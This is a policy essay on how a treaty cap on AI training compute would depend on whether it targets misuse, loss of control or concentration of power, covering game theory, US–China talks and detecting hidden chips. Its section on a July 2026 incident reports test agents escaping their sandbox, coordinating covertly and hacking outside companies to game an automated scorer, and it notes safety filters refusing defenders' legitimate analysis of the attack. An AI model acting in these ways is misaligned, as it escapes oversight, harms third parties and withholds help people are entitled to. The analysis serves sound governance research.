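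The consortium's research could also weaken the cap for everyone else. Hausenloy and colleagues warn that its work on safer designs might show how to get the same ability from a smaller network, and that anyone who applied the method to today's largest models could make them far more capable. They want the consortium to vet its results before sharing them, even with researchers from member states. Because wider participation makes leaks more likely, they suggest that many countries join the ban but only a few take part in the most advanced research.

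### Safeguards, publication and internal use

A developer that filters dangerous requests, checks its customers and protects its model weights reduces the danger of misuse, and could reasonably ask for a higher limit. Those measures do much less against loss of control, because the danger may not come from a user. Reducing that danger depends on whether the developer can confine the model, notice when it acts against instructions, and show what goals it has.

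*Taking control* includes evidence about both misuse and loss of control in its examples of what regulators might demand from developers who train below the ban. One is proof that getting past a model's safeguards would cost an attacker more than, say, $100,000. Another is a convincing case that the model cannot deceive people on its own initiative. A model could meet the first condition and fail the second. The paper concedes that experts do not yet know how to prove safety in this way.

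The rules on published weights would differ even more. Publication matters more than training for preventing misuse, because anyone with the weights can remove a model's refusals, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss-120b. A treaty against misuse might allow training up to 10^26 FLOP on a developer's own servers but forbid anyone to publish a model that fails a test for biological risk, however little compute it took to train. Barnett and Scher expect companies to publish highly capable models if governments don't intervene, and think this would drastically increase the risk from malicious people.

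Publishing a model's weights also makes loss of control worse, but the danger may already exist when training ends. MIRI's draft treats publication as the lesser concern, since it lets people keep using models whose weights are already public. That concession is reasonable if the fear is that a future system will take over, but it is a serious gap if the fear is that someone will use existing models to make a pathogen.

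A treaty against misuse could largely ignore what happens inside a company, apart from theft and dishonest staff. For a treaty against loss of control, the period before release may matter most, because developers then run their strongest models with the fewest safeguards, often on machines connected to their own research systems. A training cap stops companies from training models above the cap but does not regulate how they use models below it. Aguirre's proposed speed limit for running AI covers internal use in principle, but it is too high to affect most internal tests.

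### The July 2026 incident

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing several models on a set of very hard hacking exercises. Agents running on them left their closed test environment, reached the internet and broke into outside systems, including Hugging Face's systems and a customer's application on the cloud platform Modal. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that an internal research model was mainly responsible. A separate review by METR and the AI safety group Redwood Research identified 1,200 agents that had exchanged messages through an unauthorised channel, about 700 of which joined the attack on Hugging Face (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*).

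In its first statement, on 21 July, OpenAI (2026) wrote that the agents were trying to obtain the test's solutions. METR and Redwood found that the agents already knew how to produce the answers. They broke into Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked, so that they could make it accept answers they had not earned. OpenAI later explained that its scorer didn't make the check they were trying to defeat, so the effort gained them nothing.

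The incident supports concern about loss of control much more directly than concern about misuse. OpenAI calls it a "warning shot" and writes that the agents took "dangerous actions that no human directed". Some agents noted in their reasoning that the intrusion was probably unauthorised but went ahead, while others refused to take part. Semafor's *OpenAI agent hacks another AI startup in security test* (2026) points out that safety researchers had predicted for decades that AI systems would seek extra capabilities to reach a goal, as these agents did with internet access.

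OpenAI discovered its own role on 20 July, about a week after the main break-in and four days after Hugging Face made the attack public. Rules for released models would not have helped, because OpenAI never intended to release the main model. Bailey (2026), in *An OpenAI Model Escaped Its Sandbox and Broke Into Another Company*, adds that the frontier AI laws of California, Illinois and New York would not have required the incident to be reported.

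The incident is weaker evidence for a cap. The agents were cheating on a test and showed no sign of seeking lasting power, and OpenAI could stop them once it noticed. In a later experiment, models tried to compromise infrastructure over 100 times less often when OpenAI gave them the software and instructions of the ordinary ChatGPT product. OpenAI also calculates that its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the models breached Hugging Face. OpenAI ran these checks itself, after studying the incident, so they probably overstate how well the safeguards work, but they still suggest that measures less burdensome than a cap could have prevented this failure.

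The main model was not unusually large either. OpenAI describes it as comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, a commercial model that also took part, so a cap would have prevented the incident only if it had also ruled out a product already on sale. OpenAI found that attempts to probe the limits of the test environment became more common during reinforcement learning. If reinforcement learning produced the behaviour, a cap against loss of control would have to count the compute used in post-training, and a smaller model might behave the same way.

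The incident also bears on misuse, because OpenAI expects other people to use comparable abilities deliberately. But it shows that strict safeguards can also hinder defenders. Bailey reports that Hugging Face tried to investigate the attack with American frontier models, which refused because safety filters can't distinguish examining attack code from launching an attack. The company turned to GLM 5.2, a Chinese model that it could download and run itself. Bailey concludes that the United States needs more capable open models. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, similarly argued for "broad access to AI for every defender", as quoted in Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026).

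The lesson for MAGIC is mixed. OpenAI's agents got out through a service that let test machines fetch software, and a facility with no internet connection would have blocked this. But an OpenAI team had noticed agents using the message channel in late May, and the leaders who handled a related security problem in early July did not know what that activity meant. Hausenloy and colleagues want MAGIC's scientists to work in separate compartments so that secrets don't leak. This separation could also keep a warning from reaching the people who need it, so a rule meant to prevent misuse could make loss of control more likely.

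### Concentration of power

AI might also let a few people dominate everyone else. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) notes that this can happen even when the technology behaves as its operators intend, so neither alignment nor protection against criminals would prevent it. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, quotes one who imagines the three largest AI companies selling their data to a government for surveillance. According to *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), power can become concentrated in states as well as in companies.

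Concern about loss of control counts against exempting governments. Barnett and Scher rate four possible futures on their risk of misuse, loss of control, war and "lock-in", which means a harmful order, such as a global dictatorship, that nobody can later undo. They rate a US national project, in which Washington races to build advanced AI and control it worldwide, low on misuse because one owner can keep the models from spreading, but high on the other three. They rate an internationally coordinated halt medium on lock-in and low on the rest. The ratings are the judgements of Barnett and Scher, who favour the halt, but they illustrate how an exemption can look safe to someone worried about misuse and reckless to someone worried about loss of control.

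A government might get such an exemption without any treaty. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) describes how a state-run project could take so many of the chips that it in effect banned everyone else's frontier training. In 2024 a commission that advises the US Congress on China called for a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to reach AGI first. A limit created this way would exempt the body most able to abuse its position.

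Scher and colleagues argue that a halt reduces the danger of concentrated power, because on the present course perhaps one to ten people would control the first superintelligence. But enforcing a cap also concentrates power. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) warns that companies could capture a central authority over computing, that governments could use one to suppress dissent, and that attackers might hijack remote off switches for chips. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that officials could abuse the monitoring in their agreement, and suggest multilateral control, narrow powers and openness as safeguards.

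A cap could also protect the companies that are ahead when it takes effect, if they may keep models larger than newcomers are allowed to train. Someone worried about concentrated power would want rules on access to those existing models as well as a limit on new ones.

| Question | Misuse | Loss of control | Concentration of power |
|---|---|---|---|
| May a trusted government or joint project exceed the cap? | Yes, if it keeps the model secure | No, unless it can show that it controls the system | No single government; a joint project only if members can check one another |
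| Do safeguards on released models count? | Yes | Only if they restrain or monitor the model itself | Hardly, because the owner can remove them |
| Is publishing the weights worse than training? | Yes | No, it adds to a danger that training creates | No, it may spread power more widely |
| Does internal use need rules? | Mainly against theft and dishonest staff | Yes, from the first test | Yes, above all for secret use |

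### One cap for several reasons

People with different fears sometimes support the same measure. "Pacing the Frontier", the July petition from AI company employees, gained support after the Hugging Face incident, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*. OpenAI helped shape the petition's wording. Altman's reason for slowing down was to give society time to "harden" itself against new capabilities, which fits a fear of hackers and other attackers. Leo Gao, an OpenAI researcher who signed, compared an intelligence explosion to a runaway nuclear chain reaction. Both could support the petition because it did not specify a compute limit or any exemptions.

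Drafters of a cap would have to specify which weapons threat it should prevent. A cap meant to deny novices help with known biological weapons would have to be far lower than one aimed at new weapons, and a treaty that serves both purposes must use the lower figure. A government that cares only about new weapons would then give up a great deal of useful AI for a benefit it doesn't value, and might not sign. Adding a second purpose therefore gains only supporters who would accept the lower cap.

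Exemptions could split the same coalition. Al Ramiah and colleagues, who list many harms, would configure chips so that "authorized actors" could still run very large clusters above set thresholds. A government worried about terrorists might accept this exemption for its own laboratories. One worried about runaway AI would object to exempting any laboratory, and one worried about domination would object most to exempting its rival's laboratories.

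Adding reasons for a cap also makes it harder to lift. Scher and colleagues suggest ending their halt once alignment research has a record of success over several years, misuse controls are strong, and a globally monitored project is ready to proceed carefully. They add that leaders may also want to deal with unemployment and concentrated power first. If all of these became binding conditions, the cap would last until the last one was met.

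A single reason should decide the cap's level and exemptions, and loss of control is the best candidate. A cap without exemptions, adopted for that reason, also keeps people from misusing or monopolising the models it forbids. But a cap against misuse that exempts governments leaves them free to build a system they can't control or to use one against their rivals. Models below the cap would still need a separate rule on publishing weights, where fear of misuse favours restricting publication and fear of concentrated power favours allowing it.

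## Which target rival states could agree on

An international cap would achieve little unless the United States and China both accepted it, because companies in those two countries train most of the strongest models. Each government would have to prefer that both sides comply and believe that it could catch the other cheating. Both conditions depend on which capability the cap is meant to prevent. A government has its own reason not to build a system it fears losing control of, but it has a reason to secretly build one it expects to use as a weapon.

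### Two states and one capability

Suppose two rival states have promised not to train models with a certain dangerous capability, and each can keep the promise or secretly break it. With invented payoffs, a state gets 3 if both comply, 5 if it alone has the capability, 1 if both have it and 0 if only its rival does. A disaster, such as an AI system escaping control, leaves both states with −7, whoever caused it. Let p be the chance that building the capability ends in disaster. Both states use the same methods and so succeed or fail together, which means that p is the same whether one builds or both do. A state that builds alone can then expect

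5(1 − p) − 7p = 5 − 12p

The other payoffs follow in the same way.

| What the two states do | Payoff if the capability is safe to hold (p = 0) | Payoff if it is dangerous (p = 0.25) |
|---|---|---|
| Both comply | 3 | 3 |
| This state builds, its rival complies | 5 | 2 |
| Both build | 1 | −1 |
| This state complies, its rival builds | 0 | −1.75 |

If the capability is safe to hold, building is better whatever the rival does, so both states build and get 1 each instead of 3. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. If it is dangerous, a state that trusts its rival does better by complying (3 against 2), and a state that expects cheating does better by building (−1 against −1.75). Game theorists call this a stag hunt. Let q be the probability that a state gives to its rival's compliance. With p at 0.25, complying is better when

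3q − 1.75(1 − q) > 2q − (1 − q)

which means that q must be above 3/7, or about 43%.

The trust required falls quickly as the danger rises, from 67% if p is 0.2 to 11% if p is 0.5. If p is below one in six, no amount of trust is enough, because a state would rather hold the capability alone than have both sides go without. Two advisers using the two ends of Dario Amodei's 2023 estimate of a 10% to 25% chance of catastrophe would therefore recommend opposite policies to the same government.

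Inspection can sustain an agreement even when holding the capability has no downside. Let d be the chance that the rival discovers a secret project in time and responds by building too. If p is zero, cheating is worth 5(1 − d) + d, or 5 − 4d, which is less than 3 when d is above one half. If p is 0.1, a 22% chance of discovery is enough.

Real rivals are less evenly matched than this. The state that is ahead gives up more under an equal cap because it loses its lead, though it may keep larger models it has already trained. The state that is behind may suspect that the cap is meant to preserve that lead.

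### Where the five targets fall

Of the dangerous capabilities, offensive hacking most clearly gives a state an advantage over its rivals. Governments already use hacking tools against each other, and a state with a better tool mainly risks having it stolen. The US government's behaviour in 2026 fits this reading, including its export order on Anthropic's models and the National Security Agency's interest in seeing cryptographic findings first.

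Neither the US nor China gains if AI helps terrorists make a known pathogen, and both could suffer from the outbreak. Both have acknowledged the danger. The US AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for screening of DNA orders, and in September 2025 President Trump told the UN General Assembly that his government would lead an effort to enforce the Biological Weapons Convention with an AI verification system. China's AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0, published the same month, lists the spread of knowledge about nuclear, biological and chemical weapons among the risks of AI. AI help with new biological weapons is more tempting to governments, since American intelligence agencies think several states still have active programmes. A contagious agent also endangers the country that makes it, but that has not always stopped governments from developing one.

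A state gains little from a model that can replicate autonomously, because it can already run as many copies of its own model as it likes. Software that spreads freely can also harm the country that released it. NotPetya, malicious software that the American and British governments attribute to the Russian military, spread from Ukraine around the world in 2017 and hit the Russian oil company Rosneft. Replication is therefore a danger that rival states share, although Russia released NotPetya despite the risk. Scientists have pushed for a limit to prevent replication much more than governments have.

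Automated AI research brings its benefits early. METR estimates that Anthropic is already improving its models twice as fast as before, while the loss of control that people fear is still a forecast. A government could judge that each small step carries almost no risk and only later conclude that the whole sequence was dangerous. For now, states are probably more tempted to pursue this capability than to agree to limit it.

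Superintelligence is both the most valuable capability and the most dangerous, so whether rival states could agree to prevent it depends almost entirely on whether each government believes it can be controlled. No experiment has settled that question. If MIRI is right that present methods would probably lead to catastrophe, being the only state with a superintelligence would be worse than not having one. But a government that regards control as an ordinary engineering problem would expect the same system to give it a permanent lead over every rival.

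### What the two governments have said

In 2025 Washington and Beijing hardly addressed each other's concerns. The US AI Action Plan was titled *Winning the Race*. Three days after its publication, China's premier, Li Qiang, speaking in Shanghai, proposed a world AI cooperation organisation. In September Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, told the UN Security Council that the United States rejected attempts by international bodies to assert centralised control over AI.

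Direct talks began in 2026. Trump and Xi Jinping discussed AI regulation in Beijing in May, according to the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026). According to an analysis from Fudan University, trade negotiators on both sides now do most of the coordination, and the talks are likely to lean towards export controls and the governance of models. These negotiators meet often, but their involvement makes a limit on training look like one more trade concession. Asia Times (2026) reports that Chinese state media and commentators thought Washington wanted talks because it feared Beijing was getting ahead, and that they expected Washington to tighten its controls anyway.

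The United States and China held their first AI dialogue under Trump in September, while he was publicly rejecting guardrails, according to Roytburg (2026), in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*. At the White House summit that followed, Xi urged safeguards to keep AI under human control and Trump resisted curbs, according to the Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026). The two governments then announced a channel for handling AI-related incidents and a further dialogue in November (Wu (2026), in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety*).

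The White House called the new talks a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", according to Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). It also said that the two leaders had agreed to use "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel as military* (2026). The leaders' statements that they discussed super intelligence are therefore no evidence that they discussed AI far beyond human ability.

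Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Trump told NBC that they both favoured "at least minimum guardrails" but had not gone into what "minimum" meant, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). He said the same day that he opposed strong regulations to control and suppress the technology and would not allow them. Three days earlier, his government had announced tighter limits on Chinese access to advanced AI chips.

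The most definite promise concerned weapons. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)). This goes beyond Xi's 2024 agreement with President Biden, which covered only the decision to use nuclear weapons. The new promise governs how armed forces use AI, but neither it nor the incident channel limits what companies can train.

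Public calls for restraint are weak evidence of what a government would accept. In both versions of the example, each state does better when its rival complies, so even a government that intended to cheat would call for restraint. A state would give stronger evidence by opening its largest data centres to foreign inspectors or voluntarily delaying a training run, because it would be giving up something that a cheat would want to keep.

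### Britain's proposed compact

Britain takes over the presidency of the G20, the group of major economies, in 2027. Stanciuc (2026), in *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency*, reported in September that the prime minister was presenting his country as an honest broker between the powers. On 30 November Burnham gave the plan a name, the "Manchester Compact". The government's text, the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), has humans always keeping control of AI as its core principle, followed by four guardrails:

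- AI does what people want, and people can tell when it is going wrong and step in;
- developers are open about the risks they know of and report incidents quickly;
- independent experts can check how developers manage those risks;
- AI serves good purposes, such as science and medicine, and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

The text mentions no compute limit or prohibited capability, but Burnham's reason for urgency is automated AI research, which he described as approaching a tipping point where AI improves itself without human direction. He relied on a letter from the AI Security Institute, and *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026) prints the passages he read to a parliamentary committee. The institute is "highly uncertain" but believes that AI could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control it. Burnham also told the committee that the National Cyber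 Security Centre had received more reports of AI-assisted attacks in November than in the previous six months combined.

The third guardrail could matter most for a cap. Burnham suggested that independent experts might work inside the companies' laboratories. They could learn how much compute a run used and what the resulting model could do, neither of which a satellite can show. The institute has promised to publish details of new international standards before the G20 meeting in Miami.

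It is doubtful that the United States and China will join. The Greek news site ENIKOS's *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI* (2026) summarises a Politico report of American reservations, Chinese ambitions, pressure from technology companies and a very tight timetable. Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) argues that Britain can lead on guardrails against loss of control but needs both countries to take part. An agreement among willing middle powers could still produce shared tests and reporting rules, but it could not cap training in countries that stayed outside.

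### Scientists' red lines

Chinese and Western scientists have been more specific than their governments. The International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of private meetings whose participants include Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and the Chinese computer scientist Andrew Yao, issued a list of red lines in Beijing in March 2024. Under these red lines, no AI system should copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and help, take actions that unduly increase its power, substantially help anyone design weapons of mass destruction, or carry out seriously harmful cyberattacks by itself. The list also rules out any system that can consistently mislead its designers or regulators about whether it could cross the other lines.

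The list covers four of the five targets, and its ban on unapproved self-improvement is a route to preventing the fifth, superintelligence. It shows that experts from both countries can agree on what to fear. But the participants spoke for themselves and did not have to decide what their countries would give up. Their wording is also easier to accept than a cap on training compute, because a red line on hacking forbids autonomous attacks but leaves intelligence agencies free to use AI as a tool. The scientists did ask governments to register training runs above certain compute or capability thresholds. In Shanghai in July 2025, the group asked for red lines on AI behaviour that take account of a system's tendencies, which training compute can't measure, as well as its capabilities.

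### Deterrence by sabotage

States might restrain each other without a treaty. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of Scale AI, argue that no great power would let a rival build AI that gave it lasting dominance. The rival could use the AI to dictate terms to other states, or might lose control of it and endanger everyone. They therefore expect states to sabotage any such project, first through spying and covert cyberattacks and, if those fail, through open attacks on data centres. They call this standoff "mutual assured AI malfunction", after the mutual assured destruction of the nuclear age.

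In the two-state example, sabotage serves the same purpose as inspection. If a state can find and wreck its rival's forbidden project, the rival gains less by cheating, even without a signed agreement. Hendrycks and his co-authors single out one trigger for sabotage, fully automated AI research that improves itself, so their strategy proposes which capability to prevent as well as the use of force to prevent it.

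The weakness is that a state has to know when to strike. Nuclear deterrence deters an attack that everyone would recognise, but this version would have to deter a research programme that looks much like ordinary commercial work until late on. A government that waited too long would lose what it was trying to protect, and one that acted on a false alarm might start a war by attacking a data centre that was training a commercial chatbot. Hendrycks and his co-authors recommend clearer communication about how far each side would go, and building data centres away from cities. A treaty that named a target capability and a compute limit would help even more, because each side would then know what the other regarded as intolerable.

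The threat of sabotage also works best against large, visible sites, so a project small enough to hide can survive it. A state that relies on sabotage needs excellent hacking tools, which gives it another reason to refuse a cap meant to limit hacking capabilities.

### Two treaties on weapons of mass destruction

The Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, is the usual model for agreements on dangerous technology. The United States and the Soviet Union largely wrote it together in the middle of the Cold War, which shows that rivals can cooperate. But their main aim was to stop other countries from getting nuclear weapons, and the treaty let five states keep theirs in return for a promise to pursue disarmament. Washington and Beijing would have to concede much more under a cap that bound them both. The treaty is closer to a joint effort to keep dangerous models from terrorists and smaller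 states, which is a reason to treat misuse by outsiders separately from a cap on the powers themselves.

Nuclear inspectors have a more stable quantity to measure than inspectors of AI training would. The International Atomic Energy Agency treats 8 kilograms of plutonium as roughly enough to make a bomb, and that figure has held for decades, whereas a compute limit must be lowered regularly as methods improve. Even so, inspectors missed Iraq's secret programme until after the 1991 Gulf War, and North Korea left the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb three years later.

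The Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1972, bans a whole class of weapons for everyone but has no inspectors. President Nixon had given up the American biological programme in 1969, partly because nuclear weapons made it seem unnecessary. The Soviet Union signed the convention and was one of the three governments that hold its official texts. Soon afterwards it greatly expanded its own weapons programme under the cover of a civilian agency, Biopreparat, which employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 a military plant in Sverdlovsk released anthrax, which killed at least 66 people, and the authorities blamed contaminated meat. Vladimir Pasechnik, a senior scientist, defected in 1989 and revealed details of the programme, and President Yeltsin admitted the breach in 1992. Negotiations on adding inspections collapsed in 2001 when the United States rejected the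 draft.

The Soviet case shows that danger to the holder does not always secure compliance. The government continued the programme even after it killed Soviet citizens. In terms of the example, leaders either put p too low or cared too little about the loss, and d was also low, because a vaccine plant and a weapons plant look much the same from outside. Data centres have the same problem, since nobody can tell from outside whether the chips are serving customers or training a forbidden model.

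The Biological Weapons Convention has had some success. Nearly every state has joined, and no government openly defends biological weapons. The convention probably discouraged countries that had little interest in them to begin with. Nixon's decision to end the US offensive biological weapons program also suggests that agreement is easiest when a state thinks it can do without the capability.

### How small a site inspectors could find

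A compute limit has an advantage over the Biological Weapons Convention because training leaves physical traces that grow with its scale. Koopmanschap and Barten divide the inspectors' task into watching known chips, tracking new ones and finding hidden ones. They think the first two remain feasible even under a low cap, because a handful of companies make the essential parts and inspectors can switch off a known facility as a last resort. Finding hidden chips becomes much harder as the sites holding them get smaller.

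A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents draws about 10 megawatts and usually has tall cooling towers beside a building of only about 2,000 square metres, a very unusual combination. In one set of satellite images, a classifier found every data centre above 10 megawatts and missed all four smaller ones. At 1,000 H100-equivalents, the cooling units resemble those on hospitals, hotels and supermarkets. A hundred H100-equivalents fit into a 12-metre container, and electricity records would not distinguish it because millions of ordinary commercial customers use as much power.

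These limits determine which caps a cheat could break from a small site. The times below assume that chips run at full speed, but real runs would take two to three times as long.

| Cap | Hidden site of 100 H100-equivalents | 1,000 | 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 FLOP | 4 months | 12 days | About a day |
| 10^25 FLOP | 3 years | 4 months | 12 days |
| 10^26 FLOP | 32 years | 3 years | 4 months |
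| 10^27 FLOP | More than 300 years | 32 years | 3 years |

A hidden site of 1,000 chips could therefore exceed MIRI's limit in under two weeks, but would take a generation to exceed Aguirre's. A cheat might also spread one run over several small sites. Koopmanschap and Barten expect training over slow connections to make any limit harder to maintain.

Their figure for the smallest detectable site rests on a single analysis and assumes that nobody is trying to hide. Intelligence agencies may be able to detect smaller sites. If a state did try to hide, they can't rule out secret sites of 10,000 to 100,000 chips, though hiding 100,000 would be difficult. Epoch AI could trace 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to their owners. Koopmanschap and Barten think that much of the rest is traceable too, which would leave about a million unaccounted for. If a state somehow gathered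 100,000 of those in one place, it could complete 10^27 FLOP in four months.

Untraced chips matter most on the day an agreement starts. If inspectors track every new chip from the factory, hidden capacity can't grow, and it shrinks as old chips wear out. Governments could therefore begin counting chips long before they agree on a cap, and each year of counting would make a lower cap easier to trust. Inspectors would still need access to a rival's territory. Koopmanschap and Barten don't say how the United States and China would check each other's enforcement, or what would happen if one caught the other cheating.

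### Shared interest and the level of the cap

One H100 running at full speed completes 10^22 FLOP in about four months, so dividing a cap by 10^22 gives the number of H100s needed to reach it in that time.

| Target | Holding it alone | Cap it seems to call for | H100-equivalents to break the cap in four months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Help for novices with known biological weapons | Little gain, danger to both from terrorists | About 10^24 FLOP or less | About 100 or fewer |
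| New biological weapons | Tempting to a state with a weapons programme | Slightly below 10^26 | Just under 10,000 |
| Offensive hacking | Strongly tempting | Unclear, from about 5 × 10^24 to above 10^26 | 500 to more than 10,000 |
| Autonomous replication | Little gain, some danger | About 10^23 for plain copying | About 10 |
| Automated AI research | Tempting now, more dangerous later | No cap on single runs is enough | Experiments fit into sites of any size |
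| Superintelligence | Depends on the chance of losing control | Anywhere from 10^24 to 10^27 or more | 100 to 100,000 or more |

Rival states' interests align best on preventing terrorist weapons and self-copying, but this would require caps of 10^23 or 10^24 FLOP, which inspectors could hardly enforce. Such a treaty may still work, because a state gains little by developing either capability and so has less need to catch its rival cheating. But the temptation to cheat depends on everything a larger model could do, not only on the capability named in the treaty. Caps this low would also block many other capabilities, so a state that wanted stronger hacking tools or faster AI research would have a strong reason to break them.

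The same difficulty affects a cap against superintelligence. A more cautious cap would be closer to MIRI's figure, where satellites can't help expose cheats. A government that puts the chance of disaster at 50% could accept this, because in the example it need only think its rival has an 11% chance of complying. A government that puts it at 10% would sign only if inspection had a good chance of exposing cheats. A treaty needs both signatures, so the less worried government determines how much inspection there must be, and therefore how low the cap can go.

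On present evidence, Washington and Beijing could most plausibly agree on a high limit, between 10^26 and 10^27 FLOP, meant to prevent superintelligence because humans might lose control of it. Breaking the limit quickly would take a site that satellites have a fair chance of finding, and both governments already talk about human control in some form. A high limit would also restrict them least, which is part of its appeal and its main defect, since near the top of that range it might restrain nobody for years.

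Governments can lower the range by registering chips, which raises the chance of catching a cheat at a smaller site, and by sharing evidence of danger, which raises each side's estimate of p and so reduces the trust an agreement needs. Scholefield and colleagues describe a suggestion by Luca Righetti, a researcher on AI evaluations, that testers should first identify results that would unambiguously persuade policymakers, then design experiments that could produce them. His example is a randomised trial of whether non-experts could make a biological weapon. For loss of control, the equivalent might be a joint investigation of an escape like the one at Hugging Face, with both countries' scientists reading the same logs. The incident channel agreed in September could carry such evidence, if either government were willing to report its own companies' failures to the other.
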